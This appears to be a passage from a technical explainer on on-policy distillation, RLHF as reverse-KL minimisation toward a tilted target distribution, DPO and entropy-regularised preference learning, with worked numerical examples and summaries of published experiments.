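so rₜ works as a reward for each token. A token that the student gave probability 0.1 and the teacher gives 0.5 earns +1.6. One that the student gave 0.2 and the teacher gives 0.01 earns −3.0. The teacher doesn't have to write anything, and a single pass over the student's response yields all its probabilities. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from an AI company, the method is a one-line change to existing reinforcement-learning code. RLHF code already computes a KL penalty against the base model, and one only has to put the teacher in the base model's place.

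However, the exact gradient of the reverse KL does not weight each token by rₜ alone. The choice of a token also determines which prefixes come later, so the weight has to include all later rewards:

∇KL(π_θ || p) = −E_{y∼π_θ} Σₜ Rₜ ∇ln π_θ(yₜ | y₍<t₎), with Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …

Thinking Machines Lab keeps only rₜ, which amounts to treating the student's prefixes as fixed data and reducing the next-token reverse KL at each prefix.

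The exact and per-token objectives have the same optimum if the student can match the teacher everywhere, but can have different optima if it can't. Suppose the teacher opens half its solutions with algebra and half with geometry, and the student can copy the algebra perfectly but its geometry always diverges from the teacher's by one nat. If each token is trained only on its own reward, the best opening is an even split, matching the teacher's. The exact objective adds a one-nat penalty for every geometry solution, so the best probability of opening with geometry falls to 1/(1 + e), or 27%. Unlike the per-token gradient, the exact gradient steers the student toward solutions where it can match the teacher closely.

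Using Rₜ is exact but noisy, because Rₜ can add up thousands of random terms. Thinking Machines Lab tried including later rewards, found no improvement, and left them out.

### MiniLLM and generalised distillation

In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) started from the exact gradient. They chose reverse KL because a mass-covering objective makes a small student spread probability over text that the teacher would almost never produce. But training with Rₜ was noisy, and it favoured short responses so strongly that students produced empty ones. Small students also learned to produce degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly.

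MiniLLM makes three changes to the policy gradient for the reverse KL. It computes the current token's contribution exactly, by summing over the vocabulary. It divides the later rewards by the remaining length. It also samples each token of the training text from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student, and corrects for the mixture only approximately. The resulting update no longer follows the exact gradient of the reverse KL, but students of 120 million to 7 billion parameters beat standard distillation on five instruction-following test sets.

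After a few repetitions of a phrase, a teacher usually gives high probability to another, so the tokens inside the loop receive almost no penalty. Only the tokens that led into the loop can carry one, and per-token reverse KL penalises them for their own low probability under the teacher, not for the loop that follows. The repeated phrases therefore cast doubt on the claim in Thinking Machines Lab's post that reverse KL is "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour that is likely under the teacher, although this is true of the full divergence.

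In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) instead ignored the effect of each token on later prefixes, to keep training stable and fast. Their framework, generalised knowledge distillation, lets the user choose what fraction of the training text the student generates and which divergence to reduce at each token. They distilled a T5 model of about 3 billion parameters into students of 77 to 800 million. Compared with the usual distillation methods, training on student-generated text produced gains 2.1 times as large on summarisation, 1.7 times as large on translation and 1.9 times as large on arithmetic.

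For summarisation and arithmetic, those results used *forward* KL at each token. The same divergence on fixed text did clearly worse, so in these experiments the gain came from the student's prefixes and not from a switch to reverse KL. (Forward KL at each of the student's prefixes is neither the forward nor the reverse KL over whole responses, although its optimum is still the teacher if the student can reach it.)

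### How much compute does it save?

Thinking Machines Lab first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 solutions from a stronger model, which brought it to 60% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. Nobody ran the larger fine-tuning job needed for comparison, but if the trend had continued, fine-tuning would have needed about two million solutions to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation needs 9 times less compute than fine-tuning if the solutions already exist, and about 30 times less if the developer has to generate them.

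A second experiment compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab trained the base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 gradient steps, compared with 70 for the original run. Allowing for shorter responses and smaller batches, the post estimates that distillation took 50 to 100 times less compute. That estimate excludes the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher, so it is fair for copying a skill that some model already has but does not cover learning the skill in the first place.

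The usual explanation for why learning from a teacher is more efficient than reinforcement learning is that a teacher gives one number per token, while reinforcement learning gives one per response. Liu and colleagues tested this in nine pairings of teacher and student by computing the loss on only one token of each response. A randomly chosen token was enough to improve the students' reasoning. Training on only the one or two tokens with the most extreme rewards worked as well as training on every token, and in most cases better.

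The result for random tokens is not very surprising, because on average a random token moves the model in much the same direction as the whole response does, only with more noise. The result for extreme tokens is harder to fit into the divergence view. Selecting them changes the objective, and some of the best-performing variants improved the students' reasoning while raising their reverse KL to the teacher.

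### Gradient noise near the teacher and far from it

Huang and colleagues asked when on-policy distillation should beat fine-tuning on the teacher's responses, given that both have the same fixed target. Their answer depends on how noisy the two gradient estimates are. From m sampled responses, the estimates are

- supervised: (1/m) Σᵢ ∇ln π_θ(yᵢ), with the yᵢ from the teacher;
- on-policy: (1/m) Σᵢ ln[p(yᵢ)/π_θ(yᵢ)] ∇ln π_θ(yᵢ), with the yᵢ from the student.

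When the student already equals the teacher, the correct update is zero. Every log ratio in the on-policy estimate is then zero, so the estimate is zero for every batch and on-policy distillation leaves the student unchanged. The supervised estimate is zero only on average. Its covariance for a batch of m samples is F/m, where F is the Fisher information, the average of ∇ln π_θ(y) multiplied by its own transpose. Supervised training therefore keeps moving the student away from the teacher even after the two match. By continuity, the on-policy estimate is also less noisy than the supervised one when the student is close to the teacher.

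The on-policy estimate has zero noise at the target partly because of the choice of estimator. Differentiating the reverse KL gives a weight of ln(p/π_θ) − 1, and one may drop the −1 because its contribution averages to zero. Keeping it would give the on-policy estimate noise of exactly F/m as well. Supervised distillation on the teacher's full next-token distributions, as in the "Paris" example, also has zero gradient at the target. So part of the advantage comes from using the teacher's probabilities, which fine-tuning on text ignores.

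Far from the teacher, the order can reverse. Take a prompt with one good and one bad response, and a student with a single parameter, the log-odds of the bad one. The student gives each response half the time. The variance of an estimate from one response is then:

| Teacher's probability for the bad response | Supervised | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1.9 |

In the second row, the teacher nearly always gives the good response, so the supervised estimate is almost always −0.5. The student still gives the bad response half the time, with a log ratio of ln(0.001/0.5) = −6.2, compared with +0.7 for the good one. The on-policy estimate is therefore −3.1 when the student gives the bad response and −0.35 when it gives the good one. Huang and colleagues prove that as the teacher's probability ε for outputs the student still produces goes to zero, the on-policy variance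 grows with the square of ln(1/ε), while the supervised variance stays bounded.

They tested both regimes on mathematics. The near teachers were copies of the student after 50, 100 or 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The far teacher was JustRL, a much stronger model. The scores are averages over three test sets, in percent:

| Student | Teacher | Student before | Teacher's score | Supervised | On-policy |
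|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Itself, +50 steps | 8.1 | 13.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Itself, +100 steps | 8.1 | 17.8 | 19.8 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Itself, +200 steps | 8.1 | 23.8 | 26.1 | 26.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | JustRL | 53.6 | 72.3 | 72.9 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | JustRL | 15.3 | 72.3 | 47.5 | 3.2 |

In the last row, on-policy distillation badly damaged a student whose score supervised distillation had tripled. The close results are in the direction the theory predicts, but their margins are one point or less and each run used a single random seed.

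Noise probably explains only part of the collapse. In the two-response example, both on-policy estimates push the student in the right direction, however much they vary. A real student far from its teacher also hardly ever writes anything the teacher would write, so there is little for the rewards to reinforce. Thinking Machines Lab similarly argues that supervised fine-tuning adds new tokens to the student's repertoire and reverse KL then selects among them. This is a good reason to do supervised fine-tuning first, as the lab did in its own experiment.

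The table also shows that, with the near teachers, both methods produced a student that scored higher than its teacher, in one case by almost five points. Noise doesn't explain this, and neither does the target, since a perfect copy of the teacher would have had the same score as the teacher.

### Merging specialists

The Qwen3 models, released in 2025, are the standard industrial example of on-policy distillation from a large model into small ones. According to figures Thinking Machines Lab reproduces from the Qwen3 report, a student scored 67.6% on AIME 2024 when trained with reinforcement learning for 17,920 GPU hours, and 74.4% when trained with on-policy distillation for 1,800 GPU hours.

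In 2026, several developers trained separate specialists, for example in mathematics and coding, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then used the method to distil them all into one general model. Huang and colleagues describe this as common practice and cite the reports on DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3. According to a comparison by the infrastructure vendor VESSL AI, DeepSeek-V4 uses reverse KL over the full vocabulary, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash uses a policy-gradient form, which treats the teacher's log-probabilities as rewards. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that every lab justifies the approach by saying that a teacher provides feedback on each token.

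The target here is the mathematics specialist's distribution for a mathematics prompt and the coding specialist's for a coding prompt. These don't conflict, because the target is a separate distribution for each prompt, and a large enough student could match them all. If the specialists started from the same checkpoint as the student, their distributions are also likely to be fairly close to the student's, and on-policy distillation works best when they are.

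An alternative that takes less compute is to combine the specialists' parameters directly, but this doesn't define what the merged model should do on a given prompt. VESSL AI cites one comparison in which averaging the parameters scored 0.328, adding up the specialists' changes to the shared starting model scored 0.857, and on-policy distillation scored 0.937.

Thinking Machines Lab also used an earlier version of a model as the teacher, to restore instruction-following that fine-tuning on company documents had eroded. (A later section deals with why training on a model's own samples causes less forgetting.)

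### A teacher that has seen the solution

The teacher can be the same model with a better prompt. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) have the student write a solution y to a mathematics problem x. The teacher is the same network at its starting parameters, but its prompt also contains a reference solution c and an instruction to solve the problem again in its own way. The teacher only supplies next-token probabilities along the student's attempt. The target is therefore π_0(y | x, c), the base model conditioned on the reference solution as well as the problem. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) describes a reverse-KL version that rewards each token by how much more likely the reference makes it. According to Hugging Face, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also used self-distillation to train its Composer 2.5 model.

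A model can learn from itself this way only because the reference solutions are better than what it would have come up with. Suppose the references were instead the model's own unfiltered samples, and its probabilities were consistent with one another. Averaging π_0(y | x, c) over those references would give back π_0(y | x), so the average target would be the model as it already is.

The student also cannot fully match the target. The teacher has the answer in its prompt and can use it to guide the solution, whereas the student has only the problem. The student can memorise the teacher's solution to a training problem, but on a new problem it can reproduce only those of the teacher's choices that are predictable from the problem.

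Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models this way for 100 steps, with one response of at most 1,024 tokens per problem. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, rose from 37.1% to 42.5% on average over three competition test sets, while the best checkpoint from reinforcement learning reached 37.7%. The larger models gained much less, with the 4-billion-parameter model rising from 61.2% to 61.4% and the 8-billion-parameter model from 61.8% to 63.4%. Their best checkpoints did better, but picking a checkpoint by its test score inflates the result for any method. In a separate comparison on the 4-billion-parameter model, matching the full next-token distribution beat the sampled-token reward by two to three points.

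### When style dominates the divergence

Seeing a solution changes a model's style as well as the content of what it writes. Zhao and colleagues sorted tokens into mathematical (such as numerals and operators), stylistic (such as the connectives in a reasoning text) and other. Divergence could be higher on stylistic tokens than on mathematical ones, and on a few it was so high that those tokens dominated the training signal. *RLCSD* (2026) found something similar with a separate teacher. When the teacher was tuned to follow instructions and the student was not, the tokens with the highest KL were mostly connectives and structural markers, so such a teacher may pass on its style more than its ability. As in supervised fine-tuning, the size of the correction does not depend on whether a token matters for getting the answer right.

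Zhao and colleagues responded by clipping each term of the forward KL at a fixed maximum. The forward KL at one position is the sum of these terms, p ln(p/π_θ), over all tokens in the vocabulary. Clipping prevented the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from collapsing during training. Many later studies adopted it, usually with a maximum of 0.05. One of them, *Shuffled OPSD* (2026), notes that the clipped loss is not an ordinary KL.

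When the terms of the forward KL divergence are capped, their sum is no longer a divergence, and *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that minimising it can push the student away from the teacher. Suppose the student has begun to repeat itself. At the next token, the teacher would continue the repetition with probability 0.6 and end it with probability 0.4, while the student's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The term for ending it is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.28, which the cap cuts to 0.05. A capped term is constant, so it no longer pushes the student to end the repetition. The term for continuing is below the cap, and it falls as the student's probability of continuing rises. Minimising the sum therefore makes the student more likely to continue, although it is already more likely to do so than the teacher.

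| Student's probability of leaving | Forward KL | Clipped loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (same as the teacher) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| Close to 0 | Very large | −0.26 |

So among students that leave less often than the teacher, the clipped loss is lowest for one that never leaves. If the student's probability of leaving is between about 0.35 and 0.45, no term reaches the cap and training corrects the student as usual. Below that range, the term for leaving reaches the cap and training drives the probability of leaving toward zero. Above it, the term for continuing reaches the cap and training drives the probability of leaving toward one.

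To test whether this happens in practice, Huang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in four pairs of runs, with the runs in each pair differing only in clipping. The clipped runs produced between 25 and 450 times as many responses that ended in an endless loop as the unclipped runs, which never had more than two such responses among the 30 sampled at each update. Once a response was repeating itself, the clipped students gave a lower probability to ending the repetition than their teachers did, as the analysis predicts, while the unclipped students stayed close to their teachers. With the combination of settings Zhao and colleagues had recommended, the number of loops rose sharply between updates 51 and 75, within the 100 steps of the original experiments.

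This does not directly contradict the earlier finding that clipping helps, which concerned the accuracy of a smaller model, but it casts doubt on another of Zhao and colleagues' results. On the 2025 AIME problems, they found that forward KL raised the score from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps, while reverse KL reached 37.5%. But they clipped every divergence in that comparison. The large positive terms in reverse KL come from tokens that the student produces too often, and clipping removes the correction for those tokens. The experiment therefore compared two clipped losses and does not establish which divergence is better.

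## How does RLHF become divergence minimisation?

In RLHF, the reward model gives every response y a score r(y), and the language model trains to maximise

J(θ) = E_{y∼π_θ}[r(y)] − β KL(π_θ || π_0).

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses, and the second is the KL penalty. The formula doesn't explicitly include a target distribution, but one can be derived from it in a few lines of algebra. The derivation takes r as given, so it doesn't address the flawed target that results when a reward model scores responses inaccurately.

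### From reward to target

Both terms are averages over the model's responses, so they fit into one:

J = E[r(y) − β ln π_θ(y) + β ln π_0(y)].

Taking out a factor of −β gives

J = −β E[ln π_θ(y) − ln π_0(y) − r(y)/β].

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the last two terms combine:

J = −β E[ln π_θ(y) − ln(π_0(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The product π_0(y) exp(r(y)/β) is positive, but it doesn't add up to one over all responses. Call its sum Z. Dividing by Z gives the tilted distribution,

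p(y) = π_0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and replacing the product by Z·p(y) gives

J = β ln Z − β KL(π_θ || p).

Z depends on the base model, the reward and β, but not on the model being trained, so maximising J is the same as minimising the reverse KL to p. The maximum of J is β ln Z, which J reaches only when the model equals p.

The equivalence also holds before training reaches the optimum. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the gradient of J is −β times the gradient of the reverse KL to p, so every step that raises J lowers the reverse KL. If no setting of the parameters reproduces p, the model with the highest J still has the lowest reverse KL to p.

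Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the base model and rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model π_0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Reward r | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| π_0 exp(r/β), β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.48 | Z = 2.79 |
| Target p, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Target p, β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1 |

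Adding the same constant to all three rewards would change Z but not the target. Doubling all the rewards would have the same effect on the target as halving β, so a value of β means little unless we know the scale of the reward.

### Two KL divergences that are easy to confuse

Training lowers the divergence to the target, KL(π_θ || p), but usually raises the one in the KL penalty, KL(π_θ || π_0). With β = 1:

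| Model | Average reward | KL to base | J | KL to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Target | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Always response 3 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The last two columns add up to ln Z = 1.03 in every row. The base model has no penalty but is some distance from the target. The target has a penalty of 0.32 and a higher reward than the base model. A model that always gives the best response has the highest reward and the lowest J of the three.

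### What β controls

Z cancels when one compares two responses:

ln [p(y₁)/p(y₂)] = ln [π_0(y₁)/π_0(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

A response that is rarer under the base model can be more likely under the target than a common one if its reward advantage, divided by β, is large enough. In the example, responses 1 and 3 are equally likely under the target at β = 2/ln(0.5/0.2) = 2.18. The common response with the low reward is more likely above that value, and the rarer response with the high reward is more likely below it.

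GX-Chen and colleagues tested this prediction in a simulation with two high-reward regions, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1 but a lower probability under the base model. Using only the rewards and base probabilities, the formula predicted a switch at β = 0.132. The trained distributions switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Because the model could solve this toy problem almost exactly, the result confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about large networks.

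The values of β in common use can be much smaller. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³. Such a target is spread over several responses only if their rewards are almost exactly equal. (With right-or-wrong rewards they often are, which is why that case needs its own treatment.)

Some developers have chosen a desired KL divergence from the base model instead of a fixed β. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, the first project to apply RLHF to language models did this by letting a controller adjust β. The controller raised β when the model had moved too far and lowered it when the model had not moved far enough, by at most 2% per update. Each adjustment also changes the target distribution, so the target is fixed only once β has settled.

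### Reversing the penalty changes the target

If a developer penalises the model with β KL(π_0 || π_θ) instead of β KL(π_θ || π_0), the target distribution changes, so the new objective is not simply the forward KL to the original target.

The part of the new objective that depends on the model is

Σ π(y) r(y) + β Σ π_0(y) ln π(y).

To maximise it while keeping the probabilities summing to one, subtract λ(Σ π(y) − 1) and set the derivative for each response to zero:

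r(y) + β π_0(y)/π(y) − λ = 0, so π(y) = β π_0(y) / (λ − r(y)).

λ must be larger than the highest reward for every probability to be positive. As λ rises above that reward, the sum of the probabilities falls steadily from infinity towards zero, so exactly one value of λ makes them add up to one. This value usually has no simple formula. In the example with β = 1, it is about 2.35, and the optimum is (0.21, 0.22, 0.57).

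| β | Optimum with KL(π_θ ‖ π_0) | Optimum with KL(π_0 ‖ π_θ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 0.21, 0.22, 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 | 0.12, 0.13, 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁹, 7 × 10⁻⁵, 0.9999 | 0.025, 0.029, 0.946 |

At β = 1, the reversed penalty gives the best and worst responses more probability than the usual penalty does, and the middle response less. As β shrinks, the probability of the worse responses falls exponentially in 1/β under the usual penalty, but only roughly in proportion to β under the reversed one.

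Reversing the penalty slows concentration but doesn't prevent it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the probability left outside the best option is at most β times the base model's probability of those other options, divided by the reward gap between the best option and the runner-up. In the last row of the table, that limit is 0.1 × 0.8/1 = 0.08, and the actual probability is 0.054.

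The formula is older than these uses in language models. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) derived it for a planning method that searches a tree of possible moves, and showed that the method's visit counts approximate it.

Reversing the penalty does not turn the objective into a forward KL either. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for rewards in general, no fixed target has a forward KL with the same gradient. The reward term still averages over the model's samples, whereas a forward KL averages only over the target's. A developer who reverses the penalty to get mass-covering behaviour therefore gets a different target, and the objective is neither the forward nor the reverse KL to that target.

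### The base model as a prior

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for the tilted distribution as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior over responses, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and p is the posterior, the base model updated on that evidence.

One can make this literal with an imaginary judge. Subtract 2 from every reward in the example, which leaves the target unchanged, so that the rewards are −2, −1 and 0. With β = 1, let the judge accept each response with probability exp(r), which is 0.135, 0.368 and 1. The base model's responses then pass with probability

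0.5 × 0.135 + 0.3 × 0.368 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.378.

By Bayes' rule, an accepted response is response 3 with probability 0.2/0.378 = 0.53, and the other two responses have probabilities 0.18 and 0.29. So the tilted distribution is the base model's distribution conditioned on the judge accepting the response.

Training corresponds to *variational inference*, a standard way of handling a posterior that is hard to sample from. One takes a family of distributions that are easy to sample from and searches for the member closest to the posterior, usually in reverse KL. For any model in the family,

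ln P(accepted) ≥ E_{y∼π_θ}[r(y)] − KL(π_θ || π_0),

and the right-hand side is J with β = 1. The gap between the two sides is KL(π_θ || p). For the untrained base model, the left side is ln 0.378 = −0.97 and the right side is −1.30, which gives the same gap of 0.33 as before. Training closes the gap by raising the right-hand side.

Reward models usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With a reward gap of 1, people choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time, or at odds of 2.7 to 1. At β = 1, the target multiplies the base model's odds for that response by the same factor. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by the tenth power of that factor, about 22,000, as if ten independent and equally strong pieces of evidence had favoured the response. The Bayesian reading doesn't explain why a developer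 should count the evidence ten times, so the choice of β needs some other justification.

### Reaching the target without training

If p is a posterior, training is only one way to approximate it. Korbak and colleagues point out that methods that change how a model generates text without changing its parameters can target the same distribution. The imaginary judge's procedure is one such method. It draws a response from the base model, accepts it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward, and otherwise draws again. The accepted responses follow the tilted distribution exactly. In the example, each accepted response takes an average of 2.6 draws at β = 1 and four at β = 0.5.

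The compute required grows quickly as good responses become rarer. If typical responses score 5 below the maximum and β is 0.1, the judge accepts one of them with probability e⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10²². Other decoding methods, such as weighted decoding, steer token choice as the model writes. They use less compute than rejecting whole responses but only approximate the target.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish specifying a target distribution from approximating it. A trained model's bad responses could come from a failure at either step, and a developer can find out which by drawing accurate samples from the target p, even if sampling is slow. If those samples are also bad, the developer should change the reward or β before training further.

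### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO by solving the target formula for the reward:

r(y) = β ln [p(y)/π_0(y)] + β ln Z.

Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response. But Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β ln Z is the same in both, so it cancels. The probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is then

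σ(β ln [p(y₁)/π_0(y₁)] − β ln [p(y₂)/π_0(y₂)]).

DPO puts the model in training in place of p and maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, the loss is

−ln σ(β ln [π_θ(y_w)/π_0(y_w)] − β ln [π_θ(y_l)/π_0(y_l)]).

In the running example with β = 1, response 3 is 2.65 times as likely under the target as under the base model, and response 2 is 0.97 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios differ by 1, so the loss is at its minimum when people choose response 3 over response 2 in 73% of comparisons, as the rewards imply.

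A gradient step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the model's implied ranking is more wrong, and pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

DPO and RLHF thus have the same target, but they minimise different divergences. The DPO loss is a cross-entropy over choices, so it minimises the forward KL from people's choices to the choices the model implies, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. If the model can represent p and the dataset compares enough responses, the optimum is p. If the model can't represent p, DPO and RLHF can converge to different approximations of it.

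Even a model that can represent any distribution can miss the target if the data has gaps. Suppose the dataset compares only responses 2 and 3. The loss then fixes the ratio of their probabilities but doesn't restrict the probability of response 1. The target (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) minimises the loss, but so does (0.90, 0.036, 0.064), which makes both compared responses less likely than they were under the base model.

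The DPO loss compares the model with the base model only on the responses in the dataset. RLHF samples from the model being trained, so if response 1 became too common, it would keep appearing in the samples and the penalty would counteract the increase. Zeng and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the base model never gives a third response. A minimiser of the DPO loss can put almost all of its probability on that response, while RLHF would incur an infinite penalty for doing so. A weakness of RLHF is that its reward model must estimate the reward of responses that nobody compared, but the penalty limits how far a bad estimate can shift the model.

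Experiments disagree about which of the two methods works better. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a classifier supplying the true reward. At every KL divergence from the base model, DPO got more reward than PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO used the true reward directly. Because p maximises J, no distribution with the same KL from the base model can have a higher average reward than p. PPO's lower reward therefore came from failing to reach the optimum of its own objective, not from its target. People also preferred DPO's summaries of forum posts to PPO's 58% of the time.

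Zeng and colleagues report the opposite result from a later comparison on dialogue. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated PPO's response better in 42% of cases, DPO's better in 30%, and the rest as ties. They attribute DPO's weakness to its fixed dataset and suggest collecting new preference pairs from the model as it trains.

### Is reinforcement learning the wrong framework?

Korbak and colleagues conclude from the derivation that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward alone leads to a model that gives only the top-scoring response, or only responses tied for the top score, even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. Experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation have shown milder forms of this collapse, such as repetitive or less fluent text.

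Their main argument is that reinforcement learning degenerates when it doesn't minimise a divergence, while supervised fine-tuning and the forward-KL method of Khalifa and colleagues minimise a divergence and work without reinforcement learning. This is a *double dissociation*, a pattern psychologists use to separate two abilities by finding some patients who have lost only the first and others who have lost only the second. They infer that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence, and that maximising reward is incidental.

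An obvious reply is that RLHF still maximises an expected reward, namely

r′(y) = r(y) + β ln π_0(y) − β ln π_θ(y).

Korbak and colleagues accept this, but consider it a redescription that gives no reason for choosing r′. The modified reward is also unusual because it depends on the model. In the running example, r′ is 1.03 for all three responses when the model matches the target. If an ordinary reward were equal for all three, every mixture of them would score equally well. But a response's r′ falls as the response becomes more likely, which keeps the model at the target.

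The first half of the double dissociation has become less convincing empirically. Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models and agents have no KL penalty, including those for GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3. In a run on OLMo-2-7B with β = 0, reward climbed over about a million episodes while the distance from the base model rose and then levelled off. However, when Lambert and colleagues developed TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, they found that a small penalty made collapse less severe. They left it out because it also lowered reward. The optimum without a penalty is as degenerate as the theory implies, but training can produce a useful model long before reaching it.

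*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the first half better support. It traces the collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, which the KL penalty merely opposes, and proposes dividing each reward by the model's probability for that response. The optimum then produces responses in proportion to their rewards, with no need for a penalty to stop the collapse. If each update treats the divided reward as a fixed number, the average policy gradient is

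E_{y∼π_θ}[(r(y)/π_θ(y)) ∇ln π_θ(y)] = Σ r(y) ∇ln π_θ(y),

which is the gradient for minimising the forward KL from the distribution proportional to r. The fix works by turning reinforcement learning into divergence minimisation, much as Korbak and colleagues would predict.

The second half of the argument can't credit the penalty and dismiss the reward. If every reward in J is zero, training only minimises divergence from the base model, which is stable but improves nothing. The penalty explains why RLHF doesn't collapse, but the reward explains why the result is better than the base model. Reinforcement learning has also contributed techniques. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), shows that reinforcement learning's methods for reducing noise in gradient estimates also improve distribution matching.

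Whether collapse is a problem depends on what the model is for. Someone who asks for one translation may want the best one every time, and someone who wants ten varied drafts could reward the set for its variety rather than rely on the base model to provide it. Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for caring only about the single best output in translation and summarisation, but they argue that a full distribution also measures the model's uncertainty and that a model's most likely output is often poor.

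Levine's warning about conditioning on good luck applies when the model acts in a world it doesn't control. Suppose an agent's search engine returns something useful half the time. The tilted distribution over whole interactions gives useful results a higher probability than that, and no training of the agent can make them more frequent. The algebra still holds, but the agent can't match the target, so "the best decisions available" describes the optimum better than "the posterior" does.

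Korbak and colleagues acknowledge limits to their account. It takes the reward as given, so it leaves out the reward model's errors and the biases and disagreements of the people who supply the preferences. It offers little help with choosing β and other settings. It also doesn't yet explain why average reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model.

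On the last point, the target gets closer to an explanation than they suggest. When β is large, the target's average reward exceeds the base model's by about V/β, where V is the variance of the reward under the base model, and its KL from the base model is about V/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

gain in reward ≈ √(2V · KL),

which is the observed shape. In the running example V is 0.61, and at β = 1 the formula predicts a gain of 0.63, against an actual 0.65. But this describes a series of targets with different values of β. The experiments tracked single runs, whose intermediate models need not lie on that series.

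### Learning a distribution from preferences

Yun, Kim and colleagues criticise the standard objective in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, later revised as *Beyond RLHF* (2025). They regard existing theory as circular because it shows that RLHF converges to the optimum of the RLHF objective without explaining why anyone should want that optimum. They also see a dilemma in β. A regulariser should normally fade as data accumulate, but if β goes to zero, the model becomes deterministic, and if β stays fixed, the base model keeps influencing the result however much preference data there is.

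Their alternative starts from an ideal language model π* and assumes that people's choices reveal its probabilities directly:

P(people prefer a to b) = π*(a)^γ / (π*(a)^γ + π*(b)^γ),

where γ sets how sharply preferences follow the probabilities. Under this assumption a perfect reward model learns r = γ ln π*, up to a constant, and substituting that into the tilted distribution gives a target proportional to π_0 · (π*)^(γ/β). Suppose the ideal is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the base model is again (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and β and γ are both 1. RLHF then aims at (0.19, 0.35, 0.46), and lowering β towards zero moves the target towards always giving response 3. Neither is the ideal.

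The proposed correction adds γ times the model's entropy to the objective. With that bonus and no KL penalty, the optimum is π*, which is proportional to exp(r/γ). *Beyond RLHF* proves that if the candidate models include π* and the data cover the relevant responses, the forward KL from π* to the model learned this way shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. Two other methods, one close to DPO, have similar guarantees. The RLHF-like method can have a much stronger guarantee than the DPO-like one because it uses the fixed dataset only to learn a reward, which may be easier than learning a language model.

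In practice, Yun and colleagues put the KL penalty back. The optimum is then proportional to π_0^(β/(β+γ)) · (π*)^(γ/(β+γ)), a blend of the base model and the ideal, so a fixed β still keeps the model away from π*. Summarisation experiments with two sizes of the Pythia model used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries:

| Method | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters | Win rate, 6.9 billion parameters |
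|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3% | 55.6% |
| RLHF | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| RLHF with entropy bonus | 73.0% | 84.0% |

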